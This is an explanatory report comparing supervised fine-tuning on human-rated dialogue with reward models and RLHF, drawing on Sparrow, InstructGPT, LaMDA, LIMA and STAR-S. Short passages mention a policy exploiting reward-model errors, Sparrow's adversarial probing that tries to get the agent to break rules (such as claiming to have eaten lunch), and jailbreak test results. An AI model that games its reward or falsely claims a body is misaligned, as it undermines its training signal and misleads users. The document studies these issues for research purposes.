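# Supervised fine-tuning on highly rated dialogue, compared with reward models and reinforcement learning

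## Background: two ways to use human ratings

Supervised fine-tuning on highly rated dialogue is a method for turning a language model into an assistant. Developers let people converse with a model, ask raters which of its replies were good, and train the model further on those replies, which makes similar replies more likely. The better-known alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the same ratings to build a second model that scores replies, then trains the assistant to earn high scores. The direct comparison of the two goes back to Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), who built the dialogue agent Sparrow at DeepMind and described it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*.

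### Why a language model is not yet an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it and repeats the step until the text is complete. Pretraining sets these probabilities. Developers run the model over text from the web, books and code, and adjust it to predict each next token a little better. Lambert, in *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF, says this text often amounts to 5 to 50 trillion tokens.

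That objective doesn't refer to a user or a request. Lambert gives two versions of one large model the same opening words, "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The pretrained version continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a list on a web page might. The version with further training answers in a full sentence, adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

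A language model may respond less usefully to a request than to an unfinished sentence. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (Kahn, 2022). If someone asked the company's model GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with similar requests, such as to explain climate change or the big bang to a six-year-old. One exercise question often follows another on the web, so this is a reasonable prediction, but it is useless as an answer. Leike explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 continues the prompt as if it were "text on a random webpage".

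Making the model larger does not fix this. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that raters preferred the replies of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. A good prompt helps more. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred the fine-tuned one to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 given a few examples of good behaviour before the request 71% of the time. A model that gets such a prompt and no fine-tuning is called a prompted baseline, and methods that take more resources are usually compared with it.

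Researchers who train assistants use the reinforcement learning term *policy* for a language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply. If asked for the capital of France, a policy might assign a probability of 0.5 to "Paris.", 0.3 to "The capital of France is Paris.", and the remaining 0.2 to all other replies combined, including a list of more quiz questions. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change these probabilities.

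### Two uses of one comparison

Human ratings are usually collected as *preference comparisons*, in which a rater chooses the best of several replies to the same dialogue. In Lambert's example, a user asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The rater prefers a reply explaining that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones to a reply that mentions "the atmosphere and stuff" and says it's basically just physics.

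*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) puts that choice to work in the simplest way. It trains the model further to raise the probability of given example replies, here the reply about scattering. With x for the dialogue so far, y for the chosen reply and π for the policy, training minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}),$$

a sum over the tokens of the reply, in which each term is small when the model already gives the next token of the example a high probability. This is the pretraining objective again, on a much smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. As Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, explains, developers usually count only the assistant's tokens, so that the model learns to answer and not to ask. The reply about "stuff" plays no part in the calculation. The rater's verdict on it has served to keep it out of the data, and nothing more.

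The second use keeps both replies. A *reward model* is a model trained on human judgements to score replies, including replies no person has rated. Developers typically take a language model, replace its output with a single number r, and fit that number to the comparisons by assuming that the probability of a rater preferring the winner y_w to the loser y_l is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

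A one-point lead then means that raters should prefer the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead means about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change these percentages. The formula comes from Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons, and Lambert calls it a useful approximation, not a law of nature. Once fitted, the reward model can score answers to questions that no rater saw, such as "Why are sunsets red?"

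A developer can use a reward model without changing the policy. In *reranking*, also known as best-of-N, the system samples N replies and shows the user the one with the highest score. For example, when asked how to get red wine out of a shirt, it might draft eight answers and display one. This requires extra computation for every reply. Glaese and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning moves that computation into training. A developer can also use both methods.

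### The InstructGPT pipeline

The standard example of the second route is the method Ouyang and colleagues used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as raters and worked in three steps.

1. Contractors wrote good replies to prompts, some of them from customers of OpenAI and others that the contractors had written themselves. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, covering about 13,000 prompts, and obtained the SFT model.
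2. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine model replies from best to worst. One ranking of four replies contains six pairwise comparisons and one of nine contains 36. The researchers trained the reward model on all of them.
3. On about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, the SFT model wrote replies, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy towards higher scores.

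The replies in the last step are *on-policy data*, meaning that the model being trained has just sampled them. That model's own answer to "How long do I boil an egg?" is on-policy, whereas an answer by a contractor or by last month's version of the model is off-policy. On-policy training can correct the mistakes the model currently makes, while a fixed set of examples may contain none of them.

Left to itself, the third step would chase the score wherever it led. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model, in this case the SFT model from the first step. The policy maximises

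$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where the second term is the average, over the policy's own replies, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), and β sets the price. Suppose the reference model opens 1% of its replies with "Great question!" and the reward model happens to score that opening well. If training pushes the share to 80%, each such opening costs β times log(0.80/0.01), or about 4.4β, and the habit spreads only if the gain in score exceeds the cost. Glaese and colleagues used the same device for a related reason, to stop their policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply.

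The pipeline does not cleanly separate the two routes. Ouyang and colleagues chose which version of the SFT model to keep by its reward-model score, so even their supervised stage depended on the reward model. Their SFT model also learned from demonstrations, whereas the final model learned from demonstrations and rankings. A gap between those two models may therefore reflect the extra human judgements as much as the reinforcement learning, and a fair test has to give both routes the same ratings.

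### Three kinds of supervised data

The term SFT describes only the training step, not where the replies came from. In the first step of InstructGPT, people wrote them. The best-known case for small, careful collections of human-written replies is LIMA (2023). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that LIMA's 65-billion-parameter model improved greatly, without reinforcement learning, after training on 1,000 prompts with replies, 750 from sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and 250 that annotators wrote by hand. Such data can teach a model things it would never have produced unaided, but somebody has to write every reply.

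This report covers fine-tuning on model replies selected by human ratings. Rating a model's replies is quicker for people than writing replies themselves, and conversations already rated for another purpose can be reused. Glaese and colleagues trained on replies that raters preferred and on dialogues that raters judged good and within the rules.

OpenAI sold a model, text-davinci-002, that was trained partly in this way, and for months many of its users did not know it. A footnote to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that the InstructGPT models available to customers were trained with a "similar but slightly different training method". Outside researchers still described text-davinci-002 as a product of RLHF until a post entitled *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected them. A commenter on that post reports OpenAI's later description, which says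 that the company fine-tuned the model on human demonstrations and on model samples that raters had scored 7 out of 7. *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, by Scale AI, which supplied OpenAI with human feedback, gives a consistent account and says that the successor, text-davinci-003, was the one trained with a reward model and PPO. Knowledgeable people mistook one kind of model for the other, which suggests that the two methods can have similar effects on a model, although this was not a controlled comparison.

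Most SFT data today consists of replies written by a stronger model, called the teacher model. Yang and colleagues trace this practice through Self-Instruct to open models such as Alpaca and Vicuna. In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 expanded a small set of human-written tasks into a large set of instructions and replies. Lambert reports that large synthetic collections with strict quality filtering now work best, and that people still write data for unfamiliar tasks, currently including professional work in healthcare and law. When a teacher model writes the replies, human judgement may enter only indirectly, through the teacher's own training.

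In practice, highly rated data and teacher-written data can overlap. Leike reportedly said that the top-rated samples for text-davinci-002 came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, fine-tuning on their best replies would copy the results of reinforcement learning without running it. Evaluating a claim that SFT "works without a reward model" therefore requires checking who or what wrote the replies.

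### What a reward model costs and what it may add

The plainest reason to do without a reward model is to save memory. During reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues had to keep five models available at once, among them the policy, the reference model and several reward models, all based on a language model with 70 billion parameters. To fit them in memory, they froze the bottom 64 layers, which the models shared, and trained only the top 16 layers of each. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs only the model it is training. Experiments have to establish whether reward models and reinforcement learning improve helpfulness and rule-following enough to justify the additional resources, and the answer could easily differ between a large laboratory and a small one.

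Reinforcement learning with a reward model can also be unstable and difficult to run. Yang and colleagues note that PPO requires complex code, heavy computing and a great deal of tuning. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for their largest policy, partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a team that ran reinforcement learning after SFT but avoided a learned reward model because they thought its noise could dominate training. That team had prompts whose answers a program could check. No program can check whether a reply to a grieving user was tactful, so for much of ordinary dialogue the only options are a learned score or no score. A learned score also allows reward exploitation, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. SFT on rated replies avoids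 this because it doesn't train the policy to maximize a score. But raters also make errors (the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time), and how many of those errors pass into the selected data is a separate question.

The drawback of selection is that it discards most of the rating data. If a rater ranks nine replies and the developer fine-tunes only on the best, eight replies and nearly all of the 36 pairwise comparisons go unused. The model trains on good answers without the tempting bad ones they were ranked against. This loss may matter most for rules, which mostly concern what an assistant must *not* do. It is unavoidable in plain SFT on the winners, but not in every method that omits a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, introduced in 2023, omits one and still trains the policy on both winning and losing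 replies.

SFT trains only on existing examples, whereas a reward model can grade new replies to new prompts, as in the third step of InstructGPT. It is not obvious that this should help, because the reward model is itself trained only on the ratings. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that passing data through a reward model can lose information but cannot create any. They tested several explanations for the success of the two-stage method and found most support for the idea that, for many tasks, recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. The ratings can then be enough to train a decent reward model even when they are not enough to train a model to write good replies directly, and reinforcement learning narrows its search to policies whose replies the reward model scores highly. If this explanation is right, the advantage should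 shrink wherever judging a reply is about as hard as writing it. Everyday conversation probably includes both kinds of request, but their proportions would have to be measured.

Few developers now treat the two approaches as mutually exclusive. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives the usual order as SFT, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning, because a model that cannot yet produce a well-formed attempt scores about zero every time and learns nothing from its scores. The reinforcement learning stage can be very large. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week run on about 10,500 processors, with over 100 million sampled attempts. A round of SFT takes little compute by comparison, but it is still unclear how much SFT can achieve by itself and how much of what it teaches survives later training.

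## How rated dialogues become training examples

Fine-tuning on rated dialogue starts with a rule for choosing which replies to copy. The loss treats every token of a chosen reply as correct, so the model is trained to reproduce any mistakes it contains. Glaese and colleagues took their examples for Sparrow from two rating tasks and used a different rule for each.

### Sparrow's two rating tasks

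In the preference task, a rater reads an unfinished dialogue and picks the best of two to five possible next turns, which may come from different models or be different samples from one model. The chosen turn is added to the dialogue, and the rater picks the next one. A model writes the user's turns as well as the agent's, so a rater can produce a whole conversation without typing anything. SFT then trains a model to produce the chosen replies.

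Most comparisons had four candidates, two of which were direct answers. For the other two, the model first wrote a search query, a program sent it to Google and returned a web page fragment of up to 500 characters, and the model answered with that fragment in its input. Raters saw the fragment beside the reply and answered additional questions, such as whether it supported the reply's claims. The researchers used those answers to train the reward model, but the rule for selecting SFT examples depends only on which candidate the rater chose.

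In the probing task, a participant sees one of Sparrow's 23 rules, such as the rule against offering financial advice, and tries to lead the model into breaking it. The same participant then judges the result on a five-step scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". Glaese and colleagues kept the agent's turns for SFT only if raters judged the dialogue at least "good" and found no broken rule. They do not define the scale that includes "good", which is not a step on the rule scale. These dialogues add examples of the agent behaving well under pressure, which ordinary preferred answers mostly lack.

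The loss also covers the label that ends each turn in Sparrow's dialogues and names the next speaker. Normally a program uses this label only to detect that a turn is over. After a user's question, however, the label is either the agent's name, for a direct answer, or the one that opens a search query. If raters tend to choose answers with evidence for factual questions and plain answers for small talk, the selected dialogues contain the search label after factual questions and the agent's name after small talk. A model trained to predict the label therefore learns when to search without an explicit rule. At run time the system compares the probabilities of the two labels and continues with the more likely one. The fine-tuned model showed evidence on 84% of the turns where raters wanted it, compared with 70% for a prompted baseline that also chose between the two labels.

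### One dialogue through the filter

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to eat raw cookie dough, and a rater sees these four invented replies:

| Reply | Search | Use in SFT | Use in the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "I ate some yesterday and felt fine." | none | none | loses to C |
| B. "No, raw flour and eggs can carry bacteria." | none | none | loses to C |
| C. "No. Food safety agencies warn that raw flour and eggs can carry bacteria." | finds an agency's page | target | beats A, B and D |
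| D. "Chill the dough for 30 minutes before baking." | finds a recipe | none | loses to C |

The rater picks C. The loss is computed on the search label, the words of reply C and the label for the next speaker, but not on the user's question, which is context here. (Glaese and colleagues don't state whether the loss also includes the words of the search query, but a model that has to write queries would need training on them.) Suppose the search label is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.4. The label then adds −log 0.4, or about 0.92, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.8, this falls to about 0.22.

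The losing replies drop out, so the SFT model gets no signal that A breaks the rule against pretending to have a body.

The reward model gets three pairs from the same choice, and C wins each one. The researchers add a distractor to each pair, a reply taken from an unrelated dialogue, so that the reward model learns to give off-topic answers low scores. When a candidate used search, they also add shortened comparisons that stop after the query or after the search result. The reward model can learn from these that a query was poor if it led to a recipe, without needing to see an answer.

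Choosing only the best reply still loses some information. B is nearly as good as C and A is a fabrication, but the choice shows only that C is better than both. The reward model can learn that B is better than A only from other comparisons, in which raters preferred replies like B to replies like A.

Raters could also mark every candidate as bad. In those cases, Glaese and colleagues added an imaginary reply to the reward model's comparison, gave it a score of zero, the expected average, and counted it as the winner. This pushes the scores of the real replies below average. SFT has no equivalent, so a developer can either leave the comparison out or train on the least bad reply. Glaese and colleagues don't state which they did.

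Suppose a participant in the probing task has to make the agent pretend to have a body. The participant asks for lunch ideas, gets three sensible answers, and then asks what the agent had for lunch. If it answers that it had a cheese sandwich, the filter removes all four replies, including the three good ones. The reward model for rules still gets the whole conversation, along with the question whether Sparrow followed the rule and the answer "No". If the agent instead answers that it is a computer program and doesn't eat, and the rater thinks the dialogue good, all four replies become targets. The trick question stays in the text as context, so the SFT model learns a good response to it.

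### How much data, and how noisy

Glaese and colleagues don't give the size of the SFT set in their methods, results or appendices. They list the data for the reward models, which came from the same rating tasks and so puts a rough limit on the set's size. Raters made 49,861 comparisons for Sparrow, of which 32,405 had four candidates. The researchers added 23,412 two-way comparisons from GopherCite, an earlier system that answered single questions with evidence. If every Sparrow comparison had one winner, raters chose about 50,000 turns and passed over about 121,000. The true number of winners is somewhat lower because some comparisons were ties and others had only bad candidates.

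The probing task produced 14,576 dialogues. Ratings were spread very unevenly across the rules, with 4,302 for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions but 284 for the one against sexual aggression. This was partly deliberate, since the researchers limited collection on the most unpleasant topics to protect the raters. Violation rates ranged from 41% for feelings and opinions to 8% for legal advice, and raters reported a violation in about a quarter of all ratings. The rule check alone would therefore keep most of the probing data.

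A dialogue that passes the check may still break some of the 23 rules. The ratings for all the rules total 27,522, fewer than two per probing dialogue, so in most cases "where no rule was broken" means that nobody reported a violation of the one or two rules checked. An agent could refuse to pretend it had lunch and then give medical advice two turns later, and both replies might become training targets if nobody checked the rule against medical advice.

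Preferred replies may not have been checked against the rules. Glaese and colleagues note that many preference raters had never done the probing or rule-rating tasks and may have picked rule-breaking replies without knowing it. In the cookie dough example, a rater could have chosen A for its friendly tone, and the SFT model would have learned to claim falsely that it had eaten a snack.

In the Sparrow project, raters judged a model, the researchers used the ratings to improve it, and the cycle repeated with the improved version. Glaese and colleagues report that the probing dialogues came from many models over the course of the work, and that earlier versions of Sparrow supplied some of the replies for comparison. Some SFT targets may therefore come from models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. If so, Sparrow's SFT model was less independent of the reward model than the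 description of the method suggests, though it is hard to know by how much.

People also disagree about which reply is best. When Glaese and colleagues compared raters' choices among three replies, leaving out ties, they found 67% agreement, where random choice would give about 33%. They also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44. This statistic corrects for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

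where D_o is the disagreement that actually occurred and D_e is the disagreement that chance would produce. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. At 0.44, raters disagreed a little more than half as much as they would have by chance. These figures come from the evaluation of finished models and not from the training data, but the task was the same. Nor were the raters careless. They had completed between five and ten practice tasks with explanations, and the researchers used data only from those who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks.

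Disagreement between raters affects the two training methods differently. If one rater prefers B to C and another prefers C to B, the reward model moves the two replies' scores closer together, which fairly reflects the evidence. The SFT set includes both replies as targets. This does little harm when both are good, as they are here. It does more harm when a rater picks a reply that is false or breaks a rule, because the model trains on that reply with full weight. A second rater who picks a better reply adds a good target but doesn't remove the bad one.

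Raters agree more when they are asked more specific questions. Glaese and colleagues had pairs of raters judge 1,078 probing dialogues again, against each harm rule separately and against a general rule not to make harmful statements. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.53 on whether a dialogue broke any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general one. Raters still agreed poorly on some of the subtler rules, such as the one against microaggressions.

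### Votes and score thresholds

Another way to deal with noise is to have several people rate each reply. For LaMDA, a family of dialogue models at Google, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) had five crowdworkers judge whether each reply was sensible, specific to the conversation and interesting. A reply received a label if at least three of the five agreed. For safety, at least two of three crowdworkers had to find no violation of each safety objective. If each rater is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right about 90% of the time. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that raters share, and where tastes differ, it adopts the majority's. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine patterns of disagreement, and that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among their crowdworkers.

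The labels are used to train one model both as a generator, which writes a reply to a dialogue, and as a classifier, which reads a dialogue and its reply and predicts the reply's ratings. For example, if someone asks "What's up?" and the reply is "not much", the correct ratings might be 1 for sensible and 0 for interesting. When the model is trained as a classifier, the loss covers only the rating and not the words of the reply. This makes bad replies useful training data, because the model can learn to recognise them without learning to write them.

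Thoppilan and colleagues ran the classifier over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data, kept 800,000 that it scored as safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and fine-tuned the generator on those rather than directly on the crowdworkers' dialogues. Human judgement affected the selection only through the classifier, which had been trained to predict it. LaMDA used no reinforcement learning, but like RLHF it depended on a learned scorer.

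Fine-tuning the 137-billion-parameter model raised the share of sensible replies from 80.2% to 92.8%, specific replies from 49.8% to 77.1%, interesting replies from 15.8% to 23.2%, and safe replies from 88% to 94.6%. The safety test used held-out conversations in which people had tried to provoke the model. Without fine-tuning, increasing the model's size from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters had raised the share of safe replies only from 84.8% to 88%.

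How much of this comes from fine-tuning on selected dialogue is unclear. When LaMDA answers a user, it also generates several candidates, removes those the classifier considers unsafe and shows the best of the rest, ranked by

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting}).$$

The scores reflect both the tuned generator and this extra step. An untuned generator with the same classifier might have achieved a good part of the improvement.

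OpenAI instead used a strict threshold for text-davinci-002, the 7-out-of-7 rule. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the company had trained the earlier text-davinci-001 the same way. OpenAI made models of this kind the default on its paid service in January 2022.

Sparrow's preference rule can select a poor reply, because the best of four replies can still be poor. A threshold avoids this by keeping only replies that a rater scored highly, but it probably covers some tasks poorly. If a model writes excellent recipes and weak legal explanations, a 7-out-of-7 rule selects many recipes and few legal explanations, which are where the model most needs to improve. The human demonstrations that OpenAI mixed in can fill such gaps.

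### Very small sets

If raters are expensive and inconsistent, a developer might prefer a few examples that experts have checked one by one. In OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison tried this with 80 question-and-answer pairs of 40 to 340 words. They first chose eight sensitive topics, such as health, terrorism and political opinion, and described the behaviour they wanted in each. On health, for example, the model should not diagnose conditions or prescribe treatment. The answers were based on these descriptions, so Solaiman and Dennison had decided what a good answer was before anyone wrote one.

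Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on a dataset that targeted particular values. As a control, they fine-tuned other models on a dataset of similar size and writing style that did not target those values. Without this control, any improvement could have come from learning to write neat answers. Three people rated each of 120 samples per model size from 1 to 5. The models trained on the targeted dataset came closest to the desired behaviour, and the effect was larger in larger models. The test covered only 40 prompts, on the same eight topics as the training data. Solaiman and Dennison also revised the dataset in response to evaluations, and they left open how well the method would work on prompts that real users write.

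*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to general helpfulness. The researchers chose many of its 1,000 examples using human ratings, in the form of votes on public websites. From the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, they took the top answer to highly rated questions if that answer had a score of at least 10. They then removed answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, used the first person, or referred to other answers. Votes show what a site's users like, and Reddit users often reward jokes and sarcasm over help, so the researchers picked the Reddit examples by hand.

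Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers that had passed their filters, and another on 2,000 unfiltered answers. GPT-3.5 rated the model trained on filtered answers half a point higher on a six-point helpfulness scale. More varied prompts also helped, while adding more data of the same kind did little. The researchers took these results as support for the view that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style for talking to users.

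Human judges rated the full LIMA model's responses at least as good as those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF, on 65% of 300 prompts, and at least as good as GPT-4's on 43%. Both OpenAI models were built on different pretrained models from LIMA's, so the comparison doesn't show which training method is better. But a very small, carefully selected dataset was enough to produce a competitive assistant in 2023.

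The set was much weaker as safety training. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, each with a handwritten reply that declined at least part of the request and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but was more likely to respond unsafely when the malicious intent was implicit. Thirteen examples can show a model what a refusal looks like, but they are too few to teach it most of the differences between acceptable and unacceptable requests.

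### Models as writers and raters

Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a model could do the raters' job. They measured agreement on 50 comparisons, giving half a point when only one of the two judges called a tie. Agreement was 82% among crowdworkers and 78% among the researchers. GPT-4's agreement was 78% with the crowdworkers and 79% with the researchers. These numbers are not comparable with Sparrow's 67%, which came from choices among three replies and left out ties. If a model agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another, there is an obvious case for letting it do most of the rating.

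Much of the later work used models to rate replies. *ALMA*, a method from the end of 2024, starts with a base version of Meta's Llama 3, about 5,000 example replies and 4,000 human judgements. Models then write more prompts and replies, and a model trained on the judgements rates them. *ALMA* reports performance close to that of Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's assistant version, and contrasts its few thousand human annotations with the millions used in traditional pipelines. One of the training options it lists for this data is SFT on the best of several replies, which is Sparrow's preference rule with a model as the rater.

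*STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) filters replies for rule-following without a human rating each one. The starting models reason in writing before they answer. The researchers give such a model a list of safety rules and a request, and sometimes make it continue from flawed reasoning that leads towards a harmful answer. If the model fails to refuse a harmful request, they add a hint that the request is harmful and have it try again. A separate safety classifier then checks the results and keeps only refusals of harmful requests and helpful replies to harmless ones. The researchers fine-tune the original model on these examples, use the new model to write the next batch, and repeat the process. The source data consists of only 5,000 prompts about safety and 1,000 about general helpfulness.

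The flawed opening stays in the training text but is excluded from the loss, so the model learns to recover from a bad start without learning to produce one. Sparrow's filter would have discarded the whole example. In the lunch example, a developer using this approach could keep the agent's claim to have eaten a sandwich, add a turn in which it corrects itself, and train only on the correction.

Wu and colleagues tested two models of 14 billion parameters on six collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The average share of harmless responses rose from about 22% to 94% for one model and from 21% to 94% for the other. Putting the rules in the prompt brought both to about 84%. Ordinary SFT on replies written with the rules in view reached 81% and 87%, so a simple version of the method produced most of the improvement, and the harder examples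 and the repetition added the rest. A model that refused everything would also score well on this measure, so it matters that the filter also keeps helpful replies to harmless requests.

The researchers scored the finished models with a different classifier from the one that filtered the data, so that a model could not score well just by satisfying the filter. When human raters get tired or disagree, their mistakes are partly random, and a larger dataset can reduce their effect. But a classifier that mistakes a certain kind of harmful reply for a safe one will tend to do so every time, so a larger dataset will contain more of those harmful replies.

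## What training on good replies teaches and what it leaves out

Once a developer has selected the replies, the loss determines what a perfectly trained model would learn from them. Call the model, or mixture of models, that wrote the candidate replies the source, and let μ(y|x) be the probability that it answers dialogue x with reply y. Let a(x,y) be 1 if the reply passes the filter and 0 if it fails. SFT minimises

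$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D^{+}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

where D⁺ is the set of accepted replies and log π(y|x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens. With unlimited data, the accepted replies to dialogue x follow the distribution

$$p^{+}(y \mid x) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\,a(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \mu(y' \mid x)\,a(x,y')}.$$

The average loss on x is the entropy of p⁺, which training cannot change, plus the KL divergence of π from p⁺, which is zero only when the two are identical. The ideal SFT model is therefore the source with the rejected replies removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. Accepted replies keep their relative proportions, so if the source writes five dull but acceptable replies for every two good ones, the ideal SFT model does too.

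### The ideal result of reinforcement learning

RLHF starts from a different objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty. With π_ref for the reference model, a little algebra turns it into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}),$$

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

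where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Only the last term of the first line depends on the policy, so the best policy is π*. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, describe this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Both ideal policies multiply each reply's existing probability by a factor and rescale. In SFT on filtered replies the factor is 0 or 1, and in RLHF it is exp(r/β), which can take any positive value. If the reward is 1 for accepted replies and 0 for rejected ones, and the replies come from the reference model, the RLHF optimum approaches the SFT optimum as β shrinks towards zero.

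The two methods also measure distance from their targets in opposite directions. SFT averages over replies in the data, so its loss is very large if the model gives almost no probability to one of them. RLHF averages over the policy's own replies, so it penalizes the policy for writing replies that the target makes improbable. The direction doesn't matter if the model can match its target exactly. Otherwise, SFT tends to make the model cover everything in the data, even if it then writes some bad replies, while RLHF tends to make it drop some good replies to avoid bad ones.

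### Three replies to one question

Suppose a user asks whether to put all their savings into one company's shares, and the source has only three possible replies. Reply A is good because it explains the risk of relying on one company. Reply B is acceptable but dull, saying it depends on the person's situation. Reply C breaks the rule against financial advice by telling the user to buy now. The table gives the ideal result of each kind of training, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C.

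| Training | A (good) | B (dull) | C (rule-breaking) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the source) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SFT on the better of two samples | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| SFT after filtering out C | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.64 |
| RLHF with β = 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

In the second row, a rater sees two independent samples and always picks the better one. C is picked only if both samples are C, which has probability 0.3² = 0.09. A is picked if at least one sample is A, which has probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Dull replies (B) become slightly more common because B beats C more often than it loses to A.

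The filter removes C and divides the other two probabilities by 0.7. Most of C's share goes to B, which was already the more common of the two. Filtering eliminates violations, while choosing the better of two replies favours good ones, but the two methods give almost the same average reward. Sparrow's SFT data combined both selection rules.

In the RLHF row, the factors exp(r/β) are about 148 for A, 12 for B and 1 for C. Multiplying them by the source probabilities and rescaling gives A most of the probability. C keeps a probability of about 0.008 because a finite reward never reduces a probability to exactly zero.

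RLHF does so much better here mostly because it gives A and B different rewards. With a reward of 1 for both and the same β, it would give about 0.285, 0.712 and 0.003, nearly the same as the filter. The result also depends on β. With the original rewards and β = 1, RLHF gives about 0.33, 0.49 and 0.18, with twice as many violations as SFT on the better of two. SFT can also improve with more candidates. Choosing the best of four, as most Sparrow raters did, gives 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01.

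These figures assume a perfect rater. If the rater picks the worse reply in a quarter of the pairs where the two replies differ, SFT on the reply rated better gives about 0.28, 0.53 and 0.20, which halves the reduction in violations. These errors would also affect a reward model trained on the same choices, but it could average them over many similar comparisons.

### When SFT takes the same step as reinforcement learning

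The two methods also resemble each other in how they train the model. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992, samples replies from the current policy and raises or lowers the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. Its average gradient is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove that SFT follows the same gradient when rewards are 0 or 1 and the current policy has just written the replies. Suppose it writes N replies, of which N₊ pass. The rejected replies have reward 0 and drop out of the sum, so the estimated gradient is

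$$\widehat{\nabla J} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{accepted}} \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = -\frac{N_{+}}{N}\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{SFT}}.$$

If 700 of 1,000 replies pass, the REINFORCE step is 0.7 times the SFT step, so changing the learning rate can make them equal. Whoever selects the data therefore sets a reward, even if nobody writes it down. Corrêa and colleagues consider this a safety risk when a developer trains on text that users of earlier models chose to share, because the users' reasons for sharing it could conflict with the developer's safety training.

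Preference comparisons don't fit this proof exactly, because whether B wins depends on the other candidate. Averaged over the possible other candidates, choosing the better of two in the example has the same effect on the first step as rewards of 1.8 for A, 1.1 for B and 0.3 for C. These rewards are the values in the second row of the table divided by those in the first, and they would change as the policy changed.

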